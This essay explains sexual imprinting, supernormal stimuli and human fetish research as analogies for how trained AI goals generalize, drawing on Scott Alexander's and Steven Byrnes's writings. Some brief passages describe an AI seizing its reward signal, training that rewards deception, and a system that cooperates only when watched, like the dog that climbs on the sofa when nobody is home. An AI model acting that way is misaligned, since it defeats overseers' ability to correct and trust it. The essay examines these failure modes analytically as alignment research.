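# Sexual imprinting and innate drives as analogies for how AI goals generalize

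## What is sexual imprinting, and why compare it with training an AI?

Sexual imprinting is the process by which a young animal learns, from whoever raises it, what a suitable mate looks like. Biologists have studied it most closely in birds. It also occurs in some mammals, but whether it occurs in humans is uncertain. The subject also interests people who think about artificial intelligence. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes have both compared how brains come to want things with how a trained AI system might.

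Sexual imprinting and AI training both have to produce a precise goal from crude signals. AI developers cannot write "be honest" into a neural network by hand, because the network consists of billions of numbers that nobody sets individually. Instead, they show it examples or score its outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs match the examples or score well. Evolution has no designer with intentions, but natural selection favours animals that court healthy adults of their own species. In many species, the genes supply only a rule for learning what such an adult looks like from whatever the young animal happens to meet.

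An everyday example is a family that wants its dog to stay off the sofa and scolds it whenever someone catches it there. Being seen on the sofa is a proxy, an easily detected feature that stands in for what the family cares about, which is whether the dog is on the sofa at all. The dog could learn to keep off the sofa, or to keep off it only while people are in the room. Both lessons fit everything the dog has experienced, and they lead to different behavior only when the family goes out. The empty house is out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations met in training. Many owners come home to a warm sofa cushion, which suggests that their dog learned the second lesson. How a goal learned from limited training signals extends to situations that training did not cover is called goal generalization.

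### Imprinting in animals

Imprinting is fast, lasting learning of a target, such as a parent or a type of mate, during a limited window of early life called the critical period. Filial imprinting determines whom a hatchling follows, while sexual imprinting determines whom it courts as an adult. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz made filial imprinting famous in the 1930s. Rantala and Marcinkowska (2011) recount in *The role of sexual imprinting and the Westermarck effect in mate choice* that goslings he hatched in an incubator attached themselves to the first suitable moving thing they saw. For some of them this was Lorenz himself, and according to *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior*, those birds also showed sexual interest in humans as adults.

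In 1992, the neuroscientist Keith Kendrick and a colleague began the clearest experiment on mammals, swapping the mothers of newborn sheep and goats. Goats fostered 21 lambs and sheep fostered 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*. In a public lecture, *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?*, Kendrick (2002) explained that the fostered animals always had access to adults and juveniles of their own species. Some grew up with a sibling of their own species and others with a sibling of the foster species. Normally raised sheep and goats in the same mixed groups served as controls.

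Once sexually mature, each animal was tested daily on its choice among tethered male and female sheep and goats. The fostered males almost always chose to socialize and mate with females of their foster mother's species. They could still mate with their own species and occasionally did, especially when they had no alternative. The fostered females' preferences shifted in the same direction, but less. Having a sibling of their own species did not weaken the effect. The controls had seen just as much of both species since birth but chose only their own, so exposure alone cannot explain the fostered animals' preferences, and the cause is probably their bond with the foster mother.

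*Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (Kendrick and colleagues, 2001) reports that the fostered animals' play and grooming came to resemble those of the foster species, while their aggression, browsing, climbing and vocalization did not change. The researchers then kept the fostered animals in flocks of only their own species for three years. The males' preference for the foster species barely changed. The females switched to mating exclusively with their own species within one to two years, though they kept some social interest in females of the foster species.

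"Resembles the animal that mothered me" is a proxy for "belongs to my species". In an ordinary flock, the same animals always fit both descriptions. Cross-fostering separates the two, and the males prefer mates that fit the proxy. Males and females had the same kind of upbringing and later the same kind of corrective experience, but only the females' mating preferences changed in response to that experience. How far later evidence corrects a badly learned goal therefore depends partly on the learner.

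Birds show the same pattern. Bressan (2020), in *In humans, only attractive females fulfil their sexually imprinted preferences*, describes Klaus Immelmann's work on zebra finches raised by Bengalese finch foster parents. The young birds later sought Bengalese finches as mates, even when adults of their own species surrounded them and siblings of their own species shared the nest. Immelmann concluded that the learning requires an unusually strong attachment, like the one parental care creates. The preference is not always permanent, though. Rantala and Marcinkowska cite experiments in which a first courtship or breeding with the bird's own species shifted it back. They also observe that sexual imprinting in birds does not really meet the classical definition of imprinting, since its critical period is long and flexible.

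Imprinting may also teach only coarse features. In the only experiment they found on ordinary variation within a species, female zebra finches spent 35 days with foster parents of their own species and later showed no preference between an unfamiliar son of those foster parents and another unfamiliar male. This is weak evidence, because the finches may have left the foster nest before the learning was complete. Still, imprinting has only been shown to teach a preference for a species, a colour form or a conspicuous ornament, not for finer detail.

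The cuckoo is an exception. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, so every cuckoo has foster parents of the wrong species, and a cuckoo that learned its type of mate from them would leave no descendants. Rantala and Marcinkowska note that cuckoos do not imprint sexually on their hosts. Mate choice can also be innate in birds raised by their own species. *Interspecific forced copulations generate most hybrids in broadly sympatric ducks* cites the discovery that female mate choice in *Ficedula* flycatchers is innate and controlled by genes on a sex chromosome. So in some lineages the genome does specify a type of mate, and imprinting is one of several ways such a preference can arise.

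### Supernormal stimuli

Inherited recognition can also lead an animal to the wrong target. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of an Australian jewel beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny like the females but even larger, and a band of small bumps near the base caught the light much as the females' dimpled surface does. Ethologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, meaning that it triggers an innate response more strongly than the natural target does.

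These male beetles court anything big, brown and glossy. That rule reliably led them to females as long as only females fit the description, so there was no selection pressure to refine it until people started throwing bottles out of cars. The cross-fostered ram learned the wrong target because his early experience was unusual, whereas the beetles developed normally and their environment changed afterwards. Both errors come from a proxy that had worked well, and someone who saw the animals only in their usual surroundings would have had no reason to suspect either.

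### The evidence in humans

Researchers cannot cross-foster human infants with another species, so they look for natural variation in early experience. In *Exposure to mother's pregnancy and lactation in infancy*, Enquist, Aronsson and colleagues (2011) studied adults who are sexually attracted to pregnancy and lactation. Children whose mothers have another baby see much more of both than other children do, and the age gap between the siblings shows how old the child was at the time. If humans imprint sexually, people with this attraction should have more younger siblings than chance would predict.

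The team recruited respondents through online groups devoted to the attraction. *Why Are Men Attracted To Pregnant Women?* (Vinopal) puts their number at 2,082. The questionnaire asked for the age and sex of every sibling and whether each was a step-sibling, half-sibling or adopted. Respondents had significantly more younger siblings than expected. The association appeared when the mother's pregnancy and nursing fell between the respondent's ages of about 1.5 and 5 years. *On Sexual Imprinting in Humans*, the thesis of co-author Aronsson, reports the same window. *Who Thinks Pregnant Women Are Sexy?*, a journalist's summary of the study (Pincott, 2011), adds that 66 percent of the men with exactly one sibling were the older child. Younger siblings who were adopted, step-siblings or half-siblings by a different mother made no difference.

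Every two-child family has one older and one younger child. If both are equally likely to join an online group and answer a questionnaire, half of the respondents from such families should be the older child. The 66 percent figure is 16 percentage points above that, but the argument depends on the assumption that both are equally likely to take part.

Alexander tested this with a survey of readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, who shared an interest in science, philosophy and current events. He reported the results in *Fight Me, Psychologists*. Of 2,965 readers with exactly one sibling, 2,118 (71.4 percent) were the older, where chance predicts about 1,483. The excess of roughly 635 is more than 23 times the standard deviation for a sample of this size, which rules out luck. The pattern held in larger families too. Among readers from three-child families, 56.8 percent were the eldest, against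 an expected 33 percent. Age doesn't explain the result either, since among readers from two-child families, those who were the older sibling were on average only about a year older than those who were the younger.

An online community can evidently attract a large share of firstborns for reasons other than imprinting, as Alexander's blog did. Alexander guessed that firstborns have more intellectual curiosity, a trait related to what psychologists call openness to experience. Openness might also make people readier to explore an unusual sexual interest or join a group about it. If the fetish groups had the same baseline as Alexander's readers, we would expect slightly more than 66 percent of their members to be firstborns. Their baseline may well be different, but until someone measures it, the raw excess of younger siblings is weak evidence for imprinting.

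The study's other checks do better, to varying degrees. One of them compares types of sibling. If being the eldest in the household makes people curious, a younger adopted brother should have the same effect as a biological one, and he apparently does not. This counts against a social explanation of the firstborn skew, though few men have adopted siblings, and an effect is easy to miss in a small group. It does not count against a biological explanation, such as a mother's first pregnancy differing from her later ones in some way that affects the child's personality. In that case, adopted children, step-siblings and the children of other women would be irrelevant, as imprinting also predicts.

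The age window is harder to explain as a general birth-order effect. A man whose only sibling is ten years younger is as much a firstborn as a man whose sibling is three years younger, and birth order gives no obvious reason for a lower limit at eighteen months. The upper limit is weaker evidence, because an effect of growing up together would also fade as the age gap widens. Neither check includes a comparison with members of online groups for unrelated fetishes.

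Alexander attempted that comparison in Slate Star Codex's *A Critical Period For Lactation Fetishes*, published in May 2019. His reader survey had asked about lactation and diaper fetishes, where a baby in the house might matter, and about five others where it should not: latex, feet, bondage, masochism and furry interests. Older siblings outnumbered younger ones in all seven groups. The skew was statistically significant only for lactation (p = 0.01), as imprinting would predict. But the usual correction for testing seven groups raises the p-value to 0.07, above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and Alexander was not much impressed by the result.

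He then compared people who had a sibling less than five years younger with people who had no siblings. Imprinting predicts more baby-related fetishes in the first group, since only children never see their mother nurse another baby. If instead having an older sibling suppresses such interests, the two groups should have similar rates, and they did. This is the more direct test, and its result went against Enquist and colleagues. But it is a null result from a blog survey, and Alexander kept the answers private because they were sensitive, so outsiders cannot easily check whether enough respondents had these fetishes for a real difference to show.

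Other work on human imprinting is similarly mixed. Aronsson's thesis used web surveys to ask about traits such as smoking and wearing glasses, for which an inherited preference is unlikely. Across many traits, people attracted to the opposite sex tended to prefer those of their opposite-sex parent, but individual results varied. For example, a mother's smoking affected her son's preferences, but her wearing glasses did not. Bressan, who studied eye colour, concludes that both men and women imprint on the opposite-sex parent, unless that parent was cold and unjustly punitive. An earlier review by Rantala and Marcinkowska found little support for the idea. Several of the best-known studies had matched photographs of people's spouses and parents, and the reviewers' examination of one of these studies led to its retraction. They also suggest that fetishes may instead come from ordinary conditioning,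 in which an object becomes arousing because it has repeatedly accompanied sexual arousal.

But there is also evidence that childhood closeness reduces later sexual attraction, a tendency called the Westermarck effect after the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck. Much of this evidence comes from Israeli kibbutzim, communal farms that raised children in peer groups. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher found only 14 marriages between members of the same peer group, and in eight of them the couple had come together in the group after the age of six. He inferred a critical period from birth to six. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, points out that 12 of the 14 couples had shared a group only after the age of three, so the same data also support a period ending at three. More evidence comes from "minor marriages", in which a family adopts a girl and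 raises her as a son's future wife. The older the girl was when she arrived, the more children the couple tended to have.

Rantala and Marcinkowska consider the evidence for this aversion in humans weak, but stronger than the evidence for positive imprinting. They also think the aversion is not strong enough to eliminate desire. The two effects could coexist. Japanese quail avoid mating with the birds they grew up with, but are attracted to other birds that look like those companions. If people are similar, growing up with a family could teach a child both to prefer people who resemble their relatives and to avoid the relatives themselves as mates.

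## What does Scott Alexander think fetishes show about AI?

After his 2019 survey, Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that he doubted "any simple critical window theory of fetishes". *What Can Fetish Research Tell Us About AI?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) offers a broader idea that does not need a critical period. It treats a fetish as the result of a brain learning an unintended category from the cues that evolution supplied. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) labelled its edition of the essay "Ha ha, only serious". Alexander admits that he studies fetishes mainly because they interest him, and that their relevance to AI is a half-joking excuse with some truth in it.

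### Evolution's "goal" and human desire

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to want what its makers want. Alexander describes evolution as if it had faced the same task. Its "goal" was for humans to spread their genes, roughly by having as many children as possible. It could not explain this to our ancestors, most of whom had no language, so it gave them instincts, chiefly sexual desire. The quotation marks around "goal" are Alexander's, and they matter because a desire that does not lead to reproduction is an "error" only by the standard of that "goal". It is not a failing in the person who has it.

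Contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children. Alexander thinks this is a big part of why couples in rich countries now average about 1.5 children, down from more than eight in pioneer times, even though today's couples can afford more. Pornography is a subtler case. If people wanted only physical sensation, he argues, simple substitutes would have replaced sex long ago, so desire must also involve attractive partners and the emotions of a relationship. Pornographic pictures and stories now imitate those too. He leaves open whether pornography keeps people from forming relationships.

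In both cases a proxy that worked for our ancestors stopped working when technology created new options. Alexander calls these "boring examples" and associates them with the AI worries of about 2015, such as a system seizing control of its own reward signal. He thinks developers might avoid such failures because even weak language models understand complicated concepts. Developers can tell a model the goal itself, which is like telling humans to want children, instead of rewarding it for a proxy. But understanding a goal is different from having it. People who use contraception know the biological purpose of sex, and they don't want eight children as a result.

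Fetishes interest Alexander more than contraception does because a changed environment does not obviously explain them. Our ancestors had feet too, so he concludes that when a man is attracted mainly to feet, something must have gone wrong in the learning itself. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten asked whether foot fetishes were as common in the ancestral environment as they are now, but nobody in the discussion had evidence either way. If foot fetishes turned out to be a modern development, they would be another example of the effects of a changed environment, like contraception.

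### How a cue becomes a category

Alexander argues that the genome cannot contain a concept such as "woman" or "man". DNA is a sequence of four chemical units that cells use to build proteins, while the concept is a pattern of connections between neurons that forms during childhood. At best, the genome contains something that attaches to the concept once the brain has learned it, with many fallible chemical steps in between. The flycatchers whose mate choice is innate are consistent with this argument, since genes can produce a reliable response to certain features without containing a concept of the species. One reader suggested that learning also has an advantage, because clothing and makeup change what men and women look like from one culture to another, so a fixed template would soon be out of date.

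Alexander then offers what he calls "zero-evidence just-so-story speculations" about the origins of particular fetishes. His explanation for foot fetishes starts with the somatosensory cortex, a strip of brain that processes touch and maps the body. The area for the feet lies next to the area for the genitals. If the genome contains something like an address for the genitals and an instruction to direct sexual urges there, a slightly wrong address would lead to the feet. Alexander adds that the genitals are at the end of the strip, so they have no neighbour on the other side. A reader replied that the cortex continues past that point and that other regions, including the primary motor cortex, border the sides of the genital area. Alexander would therefore have to explain why the error favours feet, or why errors in other directions go unnoticed.

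To explain latex fetishes, Alexander supposes that smooth skin, a sign of youth and health, is one of the inherited cues for attraction. Latex is smoother than any skin, so it could act as a supernormal stimulus, as the beer bottles did for the beetles, and outweigh the other cues. But in the earlier Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) edition of his lactation post, he used latex as an example of imprinting through early exposure to the material in a sexualized context. This is close to the conditioning theory, which according to EBSCO goes back to Alfred Binet, the psychologist who coined the term "sexual fetishism". Early exposure and an inherited preference for smooth skin both predict the same adult preference, so that preference alone is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

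The foot and latex examples also describe different faults. In the foot story, the instruction is garbled, so even a perfect learner could not recover the intended target from it. In the latex story, the cue is intact, but latex, a modern material, fits it better than skin does. This makes latex more like contraception than Alexander's argument requires. His account of furries, people with an interest in humanlike animal characters, is a clearer case of faulty generalization. Someone whose first crush is on a clever cartoon mouse could learn to like clever women or to like mice. Both lessons fit the example, and Alexander supposes that most people learn the first. Cartoons are modern too, but any first crush has incidental features that a learner could mistake for the intended target.

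Alexander regards this as ordinary category formation. Someone's category "bird" centres on sparrows, with ostriches near the edge. Moral categories form in a similar way. Adults tell a child that certain acts are good or bad, and the child extends the labels to new cases. Philosophers do this more formally. Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, while Kantians hold that some acts are wrong whatever their effects. Both condemn an ordinary murder but may disagree about killing one person to save five. Alexander compares the task to "extrapolating a three-dimensional shape from its two-dimensional reinforcement-learning shadow". Many different categories fit the same labels, just as many solids cast the same shadow.

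When the brain learns what is attractive, feelings serve as the training labels. Inherited cues make some sights arousing, and the brain has to infer what those sights have in common. Alexander suspects that if we understood the laws of generalization, even an unusual fetish would look like a reasonable mistake.

### What Alexander concludes about AI

Alexander first asks whether the genome's method could help developers put goals into a neural network, and answers "I think probably not". The method is unreliable, and it solves a problem that developers do not have. Evolution controls a person's genes but not their experiences, whereas developers can train a model directly. This limits the analogy considerably, because the difficulty of getting a concept out of DNA has no counterpart in AI training. Extending labels to new cases is still a problem for AI, since even a model trained on a million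 correctly labelled examples has to handle cases that nobody labelled.

His second conclusion concerns interpretability, which means working out what the connections inside a neural network represent. Genes somehow influence the right connections in a brain without a map of it. Alexander wonders whether evolution has in some sense "solved the interpretability problem", and whether learning how might help researchers understand artificial networks, even if they used the knowledge differently. One reader found this puzzling, since innate drives so often attach to the wrong things in people. Another replied that it is surprising that information in DNA can become a pattern of neural connections at all. The reply seems right, because a method that usually finds the correct learned concept would be worth understanding even if it sometimes missed.

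Finally, Alexander asks why some people generalize differently from others. He reports that autistic people seem to have more fetishes, citing published studies, his reader survey and his own experience. He speculates that thinking focused on local detail may favour unusual generalizations, and that some setting in an AI system may have a similar effect. A difference in survey answers is weak evidence for this. Autistic respondents may simply be franker about their interests, and a count of fetishes doesn't measure how the same people form other categories. Alexander calls the idea "potentially fruitful" and expects most of the good results to come from studying the next generation of AIs, though he thinks human fetishes can provide "more than zero useful information".

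Byrnes disputed the first of these conclusions in a comment that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Fetishes*. Developers can reward a model for its behavior, but Byrnes considers this a terrible idea because a model that behaves well for bad reasons earns the same reward as one that behaves well for good reasons, so the training can reward deception. He argued that the genome is ahead of current AI training methods in this respect, because it makes some thoughts rewarding and others not.

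Another reader objected that evolution cannot select against bad thoughts that have good results, since the genes behind them spread anyway. Byrnes replied by distinguishing two processes. Within a lifetime, the brain learns from a reward function that penalizes pain and rewards eating when hungry. Evolution shaped that function over many generations, much as a programmer might choose one for an AI. Selection acts on results, not motives, but the reward function it produced can still respond to thoughts. If Byrnes is right, Alexander dismissed the genome's method too quickly, and direct training has a weakness that more data of the same kind would not fix.

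The blogger Peter Gerdes took a more reassuring lesson from the essay. Some arguments about AI risk assume that a more intelligent system will pursue its goals more coherently, like an imaginary AI that only maximizes the number of paperclips. Humans are intelligent, and their fetishes do not seem to maximize anything so simple. But people can still pursue a peculiar goal, such as collecting rare stamps, with great persistence.

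### Are fetishes really errors?

A commenter called Erusian disagreed with Alexander, arguing that sex comes with roles, rituals and displays in every complex social species, and that an interest in these is a normal part of sexuality. Erusian added that lingerie appeals even to people who have never had sex. Alexander accepted that things closely related to sex can become arousing through conditioning. But he did not see how display could explain why some people have no erotic experience at all unless their partner wears black leather from head to toe.

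In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Erusian replied that conditioning fails to explain even the common cases. Men see many women in skirts without having sex with them, and have sex with women who wear trousers, yet people widely regard short skirts as sexy. Erusian thought this was because skirts are a feminine social display. Eating customs are similar, since hunger alone cannot explain why some people avoid pork or why others use chopsticks.

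This argument is persuasive about tastes that a whole society shares, but less so about tastes that the people around someone do not share, which is what "fetish" usually means. Erusian suggested that small communities develop their own sexual norms, but people often look for such a community because they already have the interest. Erusian also argued that if AI development is slow enough for people to respond, contact with humans and other AIs will favor cooperative systems. That pressure can act only on behavior that someone notices, so it could miss a system that cooperates only when watched, like the dog that stays off the sofa when people are around.

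Byrnes offered a simpler explanation for some of the fetishes on Alexander's list. Any physiological arousal, such as a racing heart, can contribute to sexual arousal. Pain, restraint and disgust all produce it through innate defensive reactions, so they can become sexual without resembling sex. Alexander replied that this "proves too much", since stubbing a toe or touching a hot stove causes intense physiological arousal, yet almost nobody develops a fetish for either. The explanation also doesn't cover fetishes for latex, uniforms and cartoon animals, which do not raise the heart rate.

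The point about toes and stoves is good. The point about latex fails because Byrnes claimed to explain only four items on the list, and latex was not one of them. Alexander himself thinks fetishes come from things that are "like sex along some axis", such as arousal. This is hard to test because almost anything resembles sex in some respect, and the resemblance is easy to find once the fetish is known.

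The pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed a test of Alexander's guess that an interest in spanking can develop when people encounter it long before they learn about sex. Western parents spank their children much less than they did a century ago, so if he was right, the interest should also have declined, after a delay of 20 to 30 years. Aella, who runs large online surveys about fetishes, had asked adults how often their parents spanked them and had them rate how erotic they find spanking from 0 to 5. The average ratings were as follows.

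| Recalled frequency in childhood | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never) | 1.56 | 1.27 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.27 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.30 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.44 | 1.99 |
| 4 (very regularly) | 2.19 | 1.84 | 2.32 |

The ratings rise with frequency, mostly at the top of the scale, but the correlation is only 0.07. Childhood spanking therefore accounts for about half a percent of the variation between people, so most of the interest must come from something else. Women whose parents never spanked them gave higher ratings than every group of men except those spanked most often.

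The small correlation between being spanked as a child and being interested in spanking as an adult may not be causal. Alexander considered several alternatives, including that parents with the same interest spank more and pass on the relevant genes, but he found the causal explanation more convincing. Adults with the interest may also remember more of their childhood spankings. Aella told Big Think that many people describe a single moment when they discovered their fetish, and that she is unsure how accurate these memories are.

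Gwern predicted that interest in spanking would decline over time, but in Aella's data, people with the interest are no older on average than people without it. Alexander noted that fetishes in general used to be less common, which could hide a decline in this one. One reader suggested that pornography might also have spread the interest. Another cited figures suggesting that about half of American parents still spanked their children in 1993, and that 47 percent of those with children under ten had done so in the past year. If spanking declined less than Gwern assumed, the lack of an age difference is only weak evidence against the prediction.

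### Do crude signals usually work?

In Alexander's account, the inherited cues mostly work. He roughly estimates that they lead 94 percent of men to be attracted to women, and he thinks most people's idea of what is attractive centres near the evolved target. Even a fetish rarely displaces that target altogether. The psychologist Justin Lehmiller reports that most people with fetishes can and do enjoy sex without them, although they enjoy it more with the fetish.

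How often evolution's signals fail depends on what counts as failure. The Advocate cites a 2018 survey by Lehmiller in which 65 percent of more than 4,000 Americans reported fantasies about bondage, dominance or sadomasochism. Most people have a misgeneralized drive if such fantasies count, but few do if the interest has to replace ordinary sex. The choice of target matters even more. The signals work well if the target is whom people find attractive, but they now fall far short in every rich country if it is the number of children people have. Alexander finds this shortfall in children boring, but it has affected many more people than the fetishes that interest him.

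Another reader of the essay compared sexual desire with hunger, which suggests when crude signals can be trusted. A few people eat soil or other things that aren't food, but most don't, and the body can correct mistakes because it detects nutrients within hours of a meal, several times a day. Sex leads to a child only months later, a dozen times in a life at most, and for men the child develops in someone else's body, so desire has to rely on cues that come long before the outcome. AI developers can also correct mistakes quickly when they can check an answer at once, as with a sum or a piece of code that either runs or crashes. But when they want an AI to give good career advice, they have to reward whatever sounds good at the time.

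The high success rate in humans also comes from a very long selection process. Cues that misled most of their carriers disappeared with them, so we observe only the cues that survived. A developer's first choice of training signal has not been through that kind of selection. Evolution could also work despite failing with a small minority in every generation, because each person's desires developed separately. Copies of a trained model all share the same learned goal, so a wrong goal would be present in every copy.

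## How does Steven Byrnes think innate drives become values?

Alexander left open how DNA could attach a feeling to a concept the brain hasn't learned yet. Byrnes has worked on that problem for years because he wants to know what reward function programmers should write if someone invents brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). Such an AI would learn as the brain does, building a model of the world and using it to seek reward. Byrnes looks to the human reward function for ideas.

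### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of an online series that he began in 2022 and still revises, he estimates that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and it learns from scratch within a lifetime, so its outputs are useless at first but improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the reflexes and innate drives that the genome specifies. It can act alone, for example by raising goosebumps in the cold, and it also sends the signals that train the Learning Subsystem. To simplify, squirrels and humans have similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a human's brainstem rewards gaining status.

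Goals that people can put into words, such as getting out of debt, come from both subsystems together. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and therefore came to seem good in itself. The desire lasts only while the concept keeps predicting reward.

Each subsystem processes sensory input separately. A dark shape growing larger overhead usually means that a bird is diving, and mice apparently have a brainstem detector for such shapes that connects directly to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex could not serve as this detector, because the genome cannot specify in advance which of its neurons, if any, will learn to recognize birds.

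A detector simple enough to recognize a diving bird can't recognize an insult. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another chapter of the series, Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. His understanding of the remark is a pattern of activity in his cortex, and it draws on everything he has learned about Rita, politics and conversation. That pattern has to reach an innate circuit that makes contempt hurt. Byrnes calls the difficulty of connecting an innate circuit to the right concept in a world-model learned from scratch the symbol grounding problem. Learning alone can't explain the connection, because the brain needs a signal that marks when the circuit ought to fire in order to learn it.

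### How a boot becomes a mother

Byrnes uses filial imprinting in geese as a practice case. He thinks his account of it is plausible, but he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a simple image detector in the gosling's brainstem fires whenever something roughly mother-like is in view. The detector's signal trains a "Thought Assessor", Byrnes's name for a predictor that learns from the brain's other activity and sends its output to the Steering Subsystem along a route fixed by the genome. The predictor adjusts until whatever the gosling is looking at produces a high score for "mother". When the critical period ends, the Steering Subsystem stops sending corrections, so the predictor stops changing. From then on, a high score brings reward, so the gosling finds it rewarding to look at the object, be near it and even plan to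 get near it.

A gosling can imprint on a boot as its mother because the detector is crude and works for only a few hours. This is good enough in nature, where the mother is almost always there. If the gosling sees a boot instead, the detector still fires and the predictor learns what the boot looks like. Seeing a real goose later doesn't correct this.

The jewel beetle's crude rule controls its behavior directly, whereas the gosling's detector only determines what the gosling imprints on. The gosling learns something more specific than the detector responds to, so it follows one particular goose or boot.

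Sexual imprinting fits this scheme less well. The fostered female sheep and goats went back to mating with their own species, so if a similar predictor guided them, it cannot have stopped updating permanently. The training signal would probably also have to depend on maternal care, not just on what a nearby animal looks like.

In Byrnes's sketch of children's fear of strangers, the child's predictors keep updating. The brainstem detects an adult and triggers fear unless the predictors already associate that person with safety. After a first meeting, the predictors predict fear. But if the stranger stays, plays and does nothing bad, the fear subsides and they learn to predict calm. A child can therefore get over an initial fear of a babysitter, whereas a gosling that has imprinted on a boot cannot undo the attachment.

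### Attraction

In 2025 Byrnes applied the same thinking to sexual attraction. Evolutionary psychologists explain why it is advantageous to prefer a healthy or well-resourced mate, but not how a genome could build a brain that recognizes one. For attraction based on appearance, Byrnes offers two hypotheses, which could both be true. The simpler one is that the brainstem has innate visual detectors for features of a suitable mate, and that these detectors connect directly to the circuits for sexual attraction. He thinks the brainstem has similar detectors for snakes and spiders.

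The other relies on what he calls a transient empathetic simulation, in which a person quickly and involuntarily feels a faint version of what someone else is feeling. For example, people who watch a man take a punch in the stomach tend to cringe. Byrnes thinks this happens because "his stomach is getting punched" and "my stomach is getting punched" activate overlapping patterns in the cortex, so a predictor trained on one's own pain responds weakly to his. Seeing another person's body might similarly produce faint sensations of having that body. These would give innate circuits rough information about the body's size and shape, which they could check against crude criteria for a mate. Byrnes says he is still hazy on the details.

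Byrnes also proposes that attraction can follow from a sudden jump in physiological arousal when thinking about someone. He suspects that this matters more for women. In his account, tall, famous or powerful men can do a person a lot of good or harm, so thinking about them feels high-stakes, and the resulting arousal contributes to attraction. But he concedes that he has no direct evidence that height attracts women through arousal rather than by itself. He used a related idea to explain some fetishes in a comment on Alexander's essay.

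When a reader joked that the perfect date would then consist of roller coasters, Byrnes replied that the arousal has to coincide with thoughts of the other person, and a sharp turn makes people think about the ride. Another reader cited a 2003 study in which Cindy Meston and Penny Frohlich asked people at an amusement park to rate a photograph of someone of the opposite sex. Those leaving a roller coaster gave higher ratings than those waiting to board, but only if they were riding with someone who was not a romantic partner. Byrnes gave the study little weight because the effect was small, and because one p-value was 0.049 when the study seemed to have run many tests.

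Byrnes also cautions that he wrote the post quickly, without thoroughly searching the literature, and that he is a man writing about women's attraction. He discusses mainly heterosexual attraction and assumes that some stereotypes from his own culture hold everywhere. He adds that an innate reflex is only one influence among many, so arousal caused by a threat does not make the threatening person attractive. None of these hypotheses includes a critical period, so if humans do imprint sexually, something like the gosling's predictor would have to supplement them.

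### From sympathy to self-image

Byrnes thinks that most social instincts depend on transient empathetic simulations, in which someone briefly echoes another person's feeling. Ordinary empathy can take effort and usually leads to concern, but these simulations are as involuntary as recognizing a chair. They can lead to cruelty, or to envy when someone notices a rival's joy. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes distinguishes four kinds of reward that a single innate circuit could produce, depending on whether the other person registers as a friend or an enemy and on whom that person is thinking about.

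| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: wanting them to feel good | Approval Reward: wanting them to think well of oneself |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward makes a friend's pleasure feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad, even when the friend is far away. Byrnes uses the example of a big spider to explain how a mere belief can have this effect. If the genome made only the sight of spiders unpleasant, people would soon learn to feel better by shutting their eyes. He therefore proposes that the reward function itself contains learned predictors, which generalize from seeing a spider to having reason to believe that one is nearby, so shutting one's eyes brings no relief.

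Feeling hurt by a friend's suffering most obviously leads to compassion, but people can also stop the hurt by ignoring the suffering or by persuading themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or actually fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to the suffering than that people avoid it. Part of his explanation is that people like to imagine how compassionate they appear.

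That pleasure comes from Approval Reward, the subject of *Social drives 2* (2025). It begins with enjoying praise and disliking blame from people we admire, which leads us to adopt their norms. This is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Imagining approval is also slightly rewarding, so Byrnes thinks people may do it thousands of times a day, often without noticing. He thinks we call the resulting feeling pride.

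Approval also affects which desires people regard as their own. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, the person will probably see walking as what they really want and reading as a bad habit. If their friends were bookish, it would be the other way round.

Byrnes expects Approval Reward to discourage people from breaking a norm even when they know nobody will find out, at least in the short term. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which is unnerving even for someone who knows the spider cannot escape. A dog that climbs onto the sofa when nobody is home apparently doesn't feel this unease.

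One reader objected that Approval Reward cannot explain why people began to punish those who break harmless norms, because others must already understand punishment as a sign of valuing honesty before punishing a liar can show it. Byrnes answered that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, such as missing out on pizza because a sister voted for sushi. Everyone then learns that anger signals disapproval, and people can use it to impress those they admire. The reader found this plausible but wanted to know how people come to register someone as a friend or an enemy, which Byrnes had not worked out in detail.

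### What supports the account?

The social circuits Byrnes proposes would explain a lot, but they are still hypothetical. As far as he knows, the neurons that would represent friends and enemies are "not yet known to science". He models them on two groups of hypothalamic neurons, one active in hunger and the other in fullness, that inhibit each other. He says brain imaging cannot show whether the proposed neurons exist, because the relevant cell groups are tiny and sometimes intermingled, and functional MRI does not work on the human hypothalamus.

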